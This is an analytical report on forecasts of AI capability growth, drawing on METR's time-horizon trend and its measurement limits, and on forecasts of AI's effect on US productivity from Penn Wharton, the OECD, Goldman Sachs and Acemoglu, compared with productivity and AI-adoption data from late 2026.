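Ge and colleagues' paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice the highest ceiling the June 2025 curve allows. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate, so even the bottom of the interval is about level with that ceiling.

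The two-part model's forecast held for little longer. It was close to METR's trend until July 2026, when a horizon that doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level would have reached about seven hours. Opus 4.6's horizon was well above seven hours five months earlier.

The predicted plateau has not appeared either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling every 3.6 months.

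People who extrapolated the exponential were also too cautious. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as the upper end of her main range. By early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

Ge and colleagues wrote that their goal with the curve was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, the version for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, repeats this modest aim, although its firmer title states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Ge and colleagues were right that the forecasts were fragile, but METR's original trend turned out to be too low, not too high. They had also asked researchers to check, as data came in, which models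 had forecast best, and the June 2025 midpoint failed that test.

### A test that is running out of hard tasks

METR's newest figures are also its least certain, because the best models now succeed on most of its tasks. The 2026 update of its test had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. On 8 May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

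A METR analysis of Opus 4.6 shows how much the choice of tasks and the fitted curve affect the model's time horizon. The horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had published. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and most of the gap comes from a few long ones on which the model did very well. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the model's results were now strictly better. Removing the unexpected failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

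METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation with uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time might still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, and nobody outside METR can check this without more data.

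A test without enough hard tasks could make a real plateau and a continuing rise look the same. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which has eased part of this problem for now.

### What counts as one step of progress

Hours of human work are also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same pattern. The horizon might therefore one day jump or stall without much change in ability.

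Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Without one, whether progress looks exponential or seems to be hitting a wall depends partly on the scale chosen. For example, the midpoint of 6 June 2025 exists only when the vertical axis is in minutes. On a logarithmic axis, the same logistic curve bends down from the beginning and has no midpoint.

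The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, doesn't use human times. It combines many tests into one score, also with item response theory. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models now lead the index. The index's points are no more fundamental than METR's hours, but newer models were still setting records on it in November.

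### Real work

AI capability matters for productivity only on work that people are paid to do, and there the evidence is much less favourable to AI. In November METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

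*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. Naam's extrapolation gave the best models of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's estimate for its internal work. Google's figures imply about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one.

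The comparison is rough because Naam derived the METR-style horizons from index scores, and because employees choose which jobs to give the models, so the mix may get harder as the models improve. Still, method alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Models can have a short horizon on messy work while improving rapidly on tasks that a program can check, because companies train models most effectively where they can score the answer automatically.

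Estimating G from horizons is therefore uncertain even if the trend continues. The METR researcher who described the error bars warned that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI automates. A model that needs half as many human corrections may fail in more complicated ways that each take longer to fix.

### How long the trend might last

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave Ge and colleagues first place in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids. He accepted that every exponential eventually flattens, but argued that this doesn't help predict when. In his view, someone who expects a plateau soon should model the process that drives the trend. If they don't understand that process, they should expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has, a rule of thumb called Lindy's law.

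Alexander dated the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old, so he expected about seven more years. He then assumed a Pareto distribution, under which the chance that a trend of age a lasts at least s more years is

(a / (a + s))^c

where c sets how quickly long-lasting trends become rare. With c = 1, a is 7 and s is 2, the result is 7/9, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 22%.

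The start date and the distribution are both debatable. Alexander himself calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary and wonders what a Pareto distribution means in this case. The table shows how much each assumption changes the answer.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 (years) | Chance of ending within two years, c = 1 | Chance of ending within two years, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, the year Alexander gives for GPT-1 | 9 | 18% | 33% |
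| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% | 40% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 1.7 | 55% | 79% |

The last row is plausible because the horizon has doubled much faster since 2024 than before, and whether that faster pace will continue is a question about a young trend. The estimate also depends on c. With c = 1, the median is seven more years, but the average is infinite. The average is seven years only if c = 2, and the median is then less than three years.

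Lindy's law also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment. Alexander's example is a traveller who comes across a geyser and reads when it last erupted. People began to ask how long AI progress would last once it had already become fast, so they did not arrive at a random moment.

Modelling the process would be better if anyone could do it well. One important input is how much AI already speeds up AI research, since that could delay a plateau for years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this question, and according to Newsroom America, it estimates that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other forecasters cannot use it.

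The models are also very sensitive to their assumptions. In the AI Futures Project's model, one parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to the METR researcher, changing that parameter alone can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

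## Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity that assume an adoption curve

Most forecasters who put a date on AI's productivity boom estimate its size from studies of how much AI could save on today's tasks. They estimate its timing by assuming that firms will adopt AI about as fast as they adopted some earlier technology. They seldom try to predict how capable the models will become.

### Penn Wharton: a peak in 2032

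The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, publishes the most explicit forecast path. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) used ratings of how much of each work task a language model could do to estimate that 40% of US labour income pays for work that AI could automate. He assumed that firms will eventually find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that work, which comes to just under 10% of GDP. He also assumed that they will save 25% of labour costs on the automated work, roughly the average in seven studies of AI tools.

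His ceiling also rises, because over two decades the affected share of GDP grows to about 15% and the saving gradually increases to 40%. If labour receives 60% of income, as in the earlier example, the total gain in TFP is about 1.4% with the starting inputs and about 3.6% with the later ones.

For the timing, Arnon combined US records for the personal computer, the internet, cloud computing and the smartphone. He dated each from its first mass-market product, such as the IBM PC in 1981, and treated ChatGPT's release in 2022 as the equivalent for AI. After a decade, 40 to 50% of workers were using each technology at work, and adoption then slowed sharply. He took the pattern they shared and extended it to 35 years.

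AI's projected contribution to annual TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027, 0.18 in 2030 and a peak of about 0.2 in 2032, then falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s. A little under 0.04 points is permanent, because the sectors that use AI most also have faster productivity growth and come to make up more of the economy. The forecast puts TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would be without AI.

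Arnon does not state the steepness of his curve, but the hump formula puts k at roughly 0.4. With that value and a peak of 0.2 points in 2032, the formula gives 0.17 points in 2030 and 0.08 in 2027, close to his figures. But it gives 0.04 in both 2025 and 2039, where he has 0.01 and about 0.1. His boom starts more abruptly and fades more slowly than a logistic one.

### The OECD: three borrowed curves

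The OECD has revised its projections twice since 2024. The newest version, *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), multiplies three numbers for each sector: a 30% gain on tasks done with AI, the share of the sector's tasks that AI could speed up, and the expected rise in the share of firms using it over ten years. In round numbers, a 30% gain on 40% of tasks, with a 40-point rise in adoption, raises TFP by 4.8% in a decade. Dividing by a labour share of 60% gives an 8% rise in output per hour, or about 0.8 points a year.

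The forecast bases the expected rise in AI adoption on the adoption curves of electricity, computers and the internet, and mobile phones. Ten years after each became easy to use, adoption in the United States stood at 23%, 40% and 60% respectively. Each curve keeps its shape but is shifted in time to pass through a country's current AI adoption. Adoption counts only firms that use AI in their core business, about 4% of US firms in 2024. On these curves, US adoption would reach between 30% and 60% by 2034, and the central case follows computers and the internet.

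In that case AI adds between 0.1 and 1 point a year to growth in output per hour, depending on the country, and the United States is near the top of the range for income gains. The gains are about 50% larger on average if AI follows the adoption curve of mobile phones, and about 40% smaller if it follows that of electricity. An earlier version that covered only the G7, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), puts the US gain at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year. The first version put it at 0.4 to 0.9 (OECD, 2024).

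These forecasts are all averages over a decade, so they don't show when growth would peak. The peak can be estimated by assuming that adoption follows a logistic curve that starts at 4% of firms in 2024 and levels off at 100%. If adoption reaches 60% by 2034, the curve's steepness is 0.36 and its midpoint, where growth peaks, is in about 2033. If adoption reaches only 30% by then, the steepness is 0.23 and the midpoint is in about 2038, so growth would still be speeding up when the forecast ends.

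Two features of the method are open to question. The mobile-phone curve measures adoption by people, not firms, and buying a phone is much easier than reorganising a company. The multiplication also assumes that a firm using AI in its core business uses it for every suitable task. Filippucci and colleagues would have preferred to measure how intensively firms use AI, but could not do so with the official surveys, which is partly why they chose the narrow definition of adoption.

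### Goldman Sachs: 2027, 2030 or 2034

The Goldman Sachs forecast has the largest total gain and the least explicit adoption curve. The bank's economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that AI could eventually automate about 25% of work tasks in rich countries, which would raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year over a ten-year period of widespread adoption. Briggs still used the resulting 15% total in a June 2026 interview with Goldman Sachs and again in an October note.

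The 1.5 points are an average, and the peak depends on how steeply adoption rises. If adoption climbs from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in those ten years, a total gain of 15% gives a peak of about 1.5 points. If it climbs from 1% to 99%, the peak is about 3.2 points.

Briggs and Kodnani expected AI to start measurably affecting US GDP in 2027. They based this on electric motors and personal computers, whose effects began to show up in economy-wide data once about half of the affected businesses had adopted them. In the hump formula, growth is already fastest at half adoption, so their rule assumes a substantial lag between using a technology and gaining from it.

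The boost to the bank's GDP forecast was much smaller than 1.5 points, at 0.1 points in 2027 and 0.4 in 2034 (Advisor Perspectives, 2023). Briggs and Kodnani scaled it down because the bank's existing forecasts already included some technological progress and because productivity growth tends to slow as countries develop. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy’s Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) forecasts economy-wide productivity growth of 1.7% a year through 2029 and 1.9% in the early 2030s, a modest acceleration for a technology expected to add 15% in total.

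The bank's newest evidence on timing is Elsie Peng's study of the computer era, which compared industries and found that investment in computing and communications equipment slightly reduced productivity growth for four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 points in year 12. Lichtenberg calculates that if AI follows the same timeline, starting from ChatGPT's release, the gains would arrive in about 2030 and peak in about 2034.

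These dates are less certain than they look. "Statistically significant after eight years" means that the data could by then distinguish the gain from zero, and a larger sample might have done so sooner. The economy-wide boom came about 15 years after the PC went on sale, later than the gains Peng measured between industries. The same delay from 2022 would put an AI boom in 2037. Some causes of the PC-era delay may not recur. Chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive throughout the 1980s, and the internet was of little use until enough people were connected.

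### Acemoglu: a total without a path

Daron Acemoglu's estimate has the same structure as Arnon's but no adoption curve. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs to an earlier version: AI can help with 20% of US tasks, firms will find it profitable to use in 23% of those within ten years, and it saves 27% of the labour cost. The first two numbers multiply to 4.6% of tasks. Multiplying that by the saving and by a labour share of about 57% gives a productivity gain of 0.71%, which Acemoglu later lowered to 0.66%.

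Most of the gap between Acemoglu and Arnon comes from how they read the same rating scale. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do: none, under half, 50–90%, 90–99% or all. To make comparisons easier, they also scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu took the middle score to mean that AI could do exactly half of the task, and he left that group out because he counted only tasks where AI could do more than half. Arnon used the original definition and counted the group at 70%. This is the main reason his exposed share of the economy is 40% and Acemoglu's is 20%.

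Acemoglu and Arnon both took the 23% from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. Acemoglu applied it to what firms will do within ten years, and Arnon to what they will do eventually. Neither use is obviously right for language models, which do quite different work from systems that inspect images.

Acemoglu's estimate does not include an adoption curve, so it cannot be used to tell when productivity growth will peak. The same total could come from a burst in 2028 or from growth that is still rising in 2034. The Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 projection is similar. According to the think tank Third Way, it adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade for AI investment and use.

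### The projections compared

| Projection for the United States | Total gain | Years from 2022 to half adoption | Peak yearly contribution (points) | Peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton (Arnon) | TFP: 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 | about 10 | 0.2 | 2032 |
| OECD (Filippucci and colleagues) | Output per hour: about 4–13% over ten years | about 11–16 | not given (average 0.4–1.3) | about 2033–2038 |
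| Goldman Sachs, full adoption (Briggs) | Output per hour: 15% | not given | not given (average 1.5) | not given (boost to GDP still rising in 2034) |
| Goldman Sachs, computer era (Peng) | not given | not given | 0.6 | about 2034 |
| Acemoglu | TFP: 0.66% over ten years | none assumed | not given (average 0.07) | none |

*(The OECD's half-adoption and peak dates assume the logistic curve described above. Half adoption for Penn Wharton is an approximation from the use of earlier technologies and the date of the peak.)*

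Some of the totals are gains in TFP and others are gains in output per hour. Dividing the TFP gains by a labour share of 60% turns Acemoglu's 0.66% into about 1.1% more output per hour, and Arnon's 1.5% into 2.5%. Arnon gives the same 1.5% for GDP, but that figure leaves out the machines and buildings that firms would add. On that basis, Goldman's 15% is nearly 14 times Acemoglu's figure.

The forecasts agree much more on the date of the peak than on its size, with every peak in the table falling between 2032 and 2038. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters based their curves on the same few technologies and most of them counted from about the same year. They also used only technologies that succeeded, so none of the curves allows for AI adoption stalling at, say, a fifth of firms.

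### What a different ceiling does to the peak

Suppose that 20% of firms use AI today, that it is adding 0.2 points a year to growth in output per hour, and that k is 0.4. Nobody knows whether adoption will level off at 30%, 60% or 90% of firms. Let F be the share of the ceiling already reached. Dividing the formula for the peak, G·k/4, by the formula for today's contribution, G·k·F·(1 − F), leaves

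peak contribution = today's contribution / (4·F·(1 − F))

The midpoint is ln((1 − F)/F)/k years away, and the gain still to come is today's contribution divided by k·F.

| Ceiling (% of firms) | Share of ceiling reached (%) | Peak, k = 0.4 | Peak, k = 0.2 | Size of peak (points a year) | Gain still to come, k = 0.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67 | 1.7 years ago | 3.5 years ago | 0.23 | 0.75 |
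| 60 | 33 | in 1.7 years | in 3.5 years | 0.23 | 1.50 |
| 90 | 22 | in 3.1 years | in 6.3 years | 0.29 | 2.25 |

Trebling the ceiling on adoption moves the peak from the past to the future and trebles the remaining gain, but raises the peak by only about 30%. If the ceiling is low, adoption is already slowing, so each new adopter must be gaining a great deal to produce the 0.2 points seen today. If it is high, adoption is still speeding up and each adopter must be gaining less, which largely offsets the effect of faster adoption on the peak.

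This makes AI's current contribution very useful to a forecaster, who can use it to estimate the size of the peak when adoption data cannot settle it. If the gain per adopter were fixed instead, tripling the ceiling would triple the peak. But a contribution of 0.2 points is too small to distinguish from ordinary swings in productivity growth, and Arnon's estimate for 2025 was 0.01 points.

### The case for larger gains

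The ratings behind these ceilings describe language models as they were in 2023. Critics who expect larger effects object that a ceiling drawn from them is out of date before the forecast begins, and the rapid rise in AI capability since then supports them. Adding new capabilities to the hump formula means letting the total gain G rise while firms are still adopting. Growth then has a second part:

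contribution to growth = G·k·F·(1 − F) + F·(yearly rise in G)

The hump still fades as F approaches 1, but the added part does not. If better models raised G by half a point every year, AI would keep adding half a point to annual growth after every firm had adopted it.

Both models with explicit adoption curves allow for some of this. Arnon assumes that the savings and the affected share of GDP rise. Filippucci and colleagues use a second, broader rating that includes software built on top of language models, which raises the exposed share of tasks from 20–40% to roughly 30–60%, depending on the country. They leave out robots because they are unsure whether progress in language models will carry over to robotics. Acemoglu regards robotics as the biggest unknown, and in the June 2026 interview he estimated that physical tasks make up about half of US work.

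Faster research is harder to represent with an adoption curve, because it changes the growth rate itself. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) separates inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until the market is saturated, from general-purpose technologies and research tools, whose effects last longer. An earlier paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, which Cunningham summarises, assumed that AI makes workers who do mental work 30% more productive and that such work is 60% of the economy, for a one-off gain of 18% over ten years. It then added one percentage point to annual growth for extra innovation.

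Without AI, productivity in their example grows 1.5% a year and rises by about a third in 20 years. With a one-off 18% gain from AI and an extra percentage point of annual growth, it nearly doubles (1.18 × 1.025²⁰ ≈ 1.93). The extra growth takes about 17 years to add as much as the one-off gain, so a ten-year forecast would miss most of its effect. The main weakness of the example is that they assumed the extra percentage point and did not estimate it.

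Other models project much faster growth. Under its default settings, Epoch AI's GATE model projects that world output will be growing 30% a year by 2035, because investment in computing automates more and more tasks in the model. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect growth that fast within ten years.

Arnon notes that his model leaves out AI's effect on innovation, which could raise or lower TFP growth. In an early account of their forecast, Briggs and Kodnani called the more extreme predictions "very premature", citing the limits of the models of the time. Newer models have since reduced those limits. By October 2025, Goldman's economists were naming faster adoption and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, as the main reasons their forecast might prove too low.

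### The case for smaller gains

Acemoglu, by contrast, expects AI to save less in later uses than in the early studies. The studies that found large savings mostly examined tasks with a clear right answer, which AI can learn easily, while later gains will have to come from tasks that depend on context and judgement. Allowing for this lowered his estimate of the productivity gain from 0.71% to under 0.53%.

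Goldman's measurements fit this pattern. Its economists found productivity gains of about 30% in customer support and software development but no meaningful effect across the economy, according to Fortune (2026). Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who also took part in the June interview, expects large firms and the most valuable uses to come first, followed by a long tail of tasks that firms may never automate. Even where AI can do a task, he pointed out, it needs access to the right records and has to be cheap enough to run. If he is right, the boom would peak before adoption reaches its midpoint, as in the earlier example where the first adopters gained most.

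Arnon instead assumes that the saving per task rises from 25% to 40% as AI spreads. He attributes the rise to better technology and does not separate easy tasks from hard ones. Better models could raise the saving on every task while firms move on to harder tasks, where the saving is smaller, and the forecasts differ in which effect is stronger.

Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI raises productivity by 30% where it is used, a cautious average of studies whose estimates range from 14% for customer service to 56% for coding. They count as adopters only firms that use AI in their core business. They accept that many firms try AI and few manage to integrate it, but argue that ten years is long enough for the rest to learn from those that succeed. Productivity might then follow a J-curve, falling before it rises, but they do not model this.

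### Recessions

Briggs has since found a reason to doubt that the gains will arrive along a smooth curve. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Briggs's October study of how earlier technologies replaced workers. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, held steady while the economy grew, but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. In 25 occupations that technology disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

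These findings are about jobs, and firms could still produce more with the same staff during an expansion. But if companies wait until a downturn to reorganise, part of AI's productivity gain would come in bursts. Briggs expects the timing of automation to follow the business cycle. If so, the peak year depends partly on when the next recession comes.

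## What US productivity and adoption data show in late 2026

Every dated peak in the forecasts above falls in the 2030s. If those forecasts are right, AI's effect on US productivity should now be small and growing. The newest official figures show productivity growing faster, and surveys show AI use rising, but the productivity figures are so noisy that they fit several accounts of what is happening now.

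### The latest productivity figures

On 8 December 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in the US nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Its first estimate, about a month earlier, was 3.6%. Nearly all of the revision came from output, since the estimate of hours worked hardly changed. The official estimate of GDP growth in the quarter also rose, from 3.4% to 4.3% (Mutikani 2026, Reuters).

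Annualizing one quarter's growth multiplies it, and any error in it, by about four. Growth over four quarters is steadier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported it as 2.1% in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published in November, and the revised figure is 2.4%. The 0.3-point revision came from a single quarter's data and is larger than the 0.2 points Arnon expects AI to add in its best year.

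Productivity has grown an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average since 1947. Growth also depends on the sector measured. Over the latest four quarters, output per hour rose 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and fell 0.1% in manufacturing.

The BLS publishes total factor productivity figures once a year, most recently for 2025. The table gives its breakdown of labour productivity growth in private business outside farming.

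| Period | Labour productivity (% a year) | From capital per hour (points) | From workforce skills (points) | From TFP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

TFP accounts for more than half of the improvement between 2007–19 and 2019–25, which gives some support to the view that technology is behind it. But TFP growth nearly halved in 2025, when AI use rose quickly. The 2025 figure is preliminary and could change noticeably in a later revision, because BLS calculated it from six broad types of capital instead of the usual 90.

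### How long it takes to see a change in trend

In the last four quarters, productivity grew at annual rates of 1.6, 0.8, 2.1 and 4.9%. The standard deviation of these rates, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, is 1.8 percentage points. Four quarters are too few to estimate it well, and it has usually been larger, so 2.5 points is a reasonable round figure for ordinary times.

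Averaging over n quarters shrinks the noise by the square root of n. Suppose that an economist will accept that the trend has risen only when average growth is at least two standard errors above the old trend. (The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n.) If σ is the standard deviation and δ the true rise, the average is as likely as not to pass that test when

n = (2σ/δ)²

An economist who wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise needs about twice as many quarters.

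| Standard deviation (points) | Rise in trend (points) | Quarters for an even chance | Quarters for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.0 | 13 | 26 |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 52 | 105 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 25 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 202 |

With ordinary noise, it takes about six years to have an even chance of detecting a one-point rise, and 25 years for a half-point rise. The calculation assumes that the old trend is known and that quarters are independent. If statisticians overestimate output in one quarter and correct it in the next, the errors partly cancel and detection is quicker. Booms and recessions last for several quarters, which makes detection slower.

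The same arithmetic applies to the rise in productivity growth from 1.5% in the previous cycle to 2.3% since 2019. With 48 quarters in the previous cycle, 27 in the current one and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of this 0.8-point gap is about 0.6 points. If underlying growth had not changed, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear by chance nearly one time in five. The large swings during the pandemic weaken the evidence further.

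An S-curve adds a further difficulty because the boost changes while the economist waits. In the earlier example, a technology with a total gain of 15% and a steepness of 0.4 starts contributing more than one point a year about 3.3 years before the midpoint. An economist who started averaging on that date would need about three and a half years for an even chance of noticing the boom, and by then the boost would be past its peak.

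### Estimates of the trend

Economists have better tools than a plain average, but each needs an assumption about how trends behave. The Hodrick–Prescott filter assumes that the trend's growth rate changes gradually. It chooses the trend line that minimises

(sum of squared gaps between the data and the trend) + λ × (sum of squared changes in the trend's growth)

A larger λ in the Hodrick–Prescott filter gives a smoother trend, and economists conventionally set it at 1,600 for quarterly data. The filter is least reliable at the end of the series, where forecasters need it most. With λ at 1,600, the newest observation has about three and a half times as much influence on the trend at its own date as an observation in the middle of the series does, because no later observations balance it. The Productivity Institute put the trend at 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026, the strongest since the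 boom of 1997–2005.

The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) uses a regime-switching model, in which trend productivity growth switches between a low rate, estimated at 1.3% a year, and a high rate, estimated at 3.0%. Each quarter the model updates the probability that the economy is in the high-growth regime, allowing for some chance that it has switched since the previous quarter. The model also uses real wages and consumption, which tend to follow productivity in the long run and so help separate lasting changes from temporary ones.

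The Cleveland Fed tested the model on the data economists had at the time. The model detected the speed-up of 1997 and the slowdown of 2005 within about two years. It also gave false alarms, mostly around recessions and other turning points.

Revisions to past data can change the model's estimate as much as new quarters of data can. In August 2024 the model still indicated slow growth. By November, after revisions to the national accounts going back to 2018, it gave a 41% probability of fast growth. The revisions had raised average productivity growth since 2019 by only 0.21 percentage points a year, though they raised wages and consumption by more.

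A rough calculation shows how much the latest revision matters. The San Francisco Fed, using a similar model and labour productivity data, put the probability of the high-growth regime at 57% for the end of 2025. The calculation starts from that figure, uses the Cleveland Fed's two rates, assumes a standard deviation of 2.5 points and ignores further switches. After the first three quarters of 2026, the probability is still 57% if third-quarter growth was 3.6%, and 66% if it was 4.9%, so the regime remains uncertain in either case.

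The San Francisco Fed got only 21% when it used TFP adjusted for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment. Labour productivity has outpaced TFP in recent years, as it did from about mid-1996, when firms were buying computers and the wider productivity gains had yet to appear. That is only one precedent, though, and heavy investment doesn't always lead to wider gains.

The Richmond Fed's method, described in *Forecasting U.S. Productivity* (Sarte and Taylor, 2025), defines the trend as the part of the series that takes more than about 20 years to complete a cycle. Sarte and Taylor found that trend growth in labour productivity fell from 2.5% after the Second World War to 1.4% in 2021, and forecast a recovery to 2.0% by 2030. For TFP, they forecast a rise from 0.6% to 0.9%.

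Their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the forecast does not reflect generative AI. It implies that a modest acceleration was already likely, though much of it may come from one small sector. Productivity in nondurable goods, such as food and chemicals, was falling 5.3% a year at the end of their data, and they expected it to grow 2.7% a year on average over the decade. The sector is about 7% of the economy, so this eight-point swing adds more than half a point to total growth, nearly all of the forecast rise.

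### How many firms and workers use AI

Adoption data are less noisy, but survey estimates of the adoption rate differ by a factor of more than three. The longest official record is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, it asks roughly 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses it covers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares it with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individual workers about generative AI, and with the Atlanta Fed's survey of business executives.

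Private sources give higher figures than the Census. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with McKinsey's survey and an index from Ramp, which handles payments for businesses and can see which of them paid for an AI product. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states, based on the Ramp data, that more than half of businesses now pay for AI.

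| Measure | Date | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | late October 2026 | 25 |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | around December 2025 | 32 |
| Workers who use generative AI at work (Real-Time Population Survey) | November 2025 | 41 |
| Workers who use it at work every day (same survey) | November 2025 | 12 |
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI (Atlanta Fed) | November 2025 | 78 |
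| Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 56 |
| McKinsey respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | nearly 90 |

Most of the disagreement between the adoption figures comes from which firms they count and how they weight them. Allen notes that firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. The Census Bureau's main figure gives every firm the same weight regardless of size, and large firms use AI most. The employment-weighted figure comes from a Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which found that 18% of firms used AI at the time. Ramp's customers and McKinsey's respondents are not random samples of American businesses, so their adoption rates are poor guides to the whole economy.

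These figures are all correct, but they imply different positions on an S-curve. If the ceiling is 100%, the economy is a quarter of the way up by the Census figure and more than three-quarters of the way up by the Atlanta Fed's. Workers' own answers are probably the most relevant of these to productivity, and hours of use would be an even better measure.

### Whether adoption has flattened

Changes in the survey questions make the trend harder to follow. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that adoption by this measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Fitting one curve through both series would make the change in wording look like a surge in adoption.

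A false plateau appeared just before that change. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo in which adoption by the largest companies seemed to be falling, from about 14% to 12%. Willison repeated the analysis with the broader question and found that their adoption had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Allen also saw growth slow in the second quarter of 2025. Both slowdowns were probably noise or a brief pause.

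Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every national result since the question was broadened. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Averaging four surveys at a time removes some of the noise and gives 17.5% around early December, 19.9% around late April and 23.8% around mid-September. Adoption therefore rose by 2.4 percentage points over the first 20 weeks and 3.9 over the next 20.

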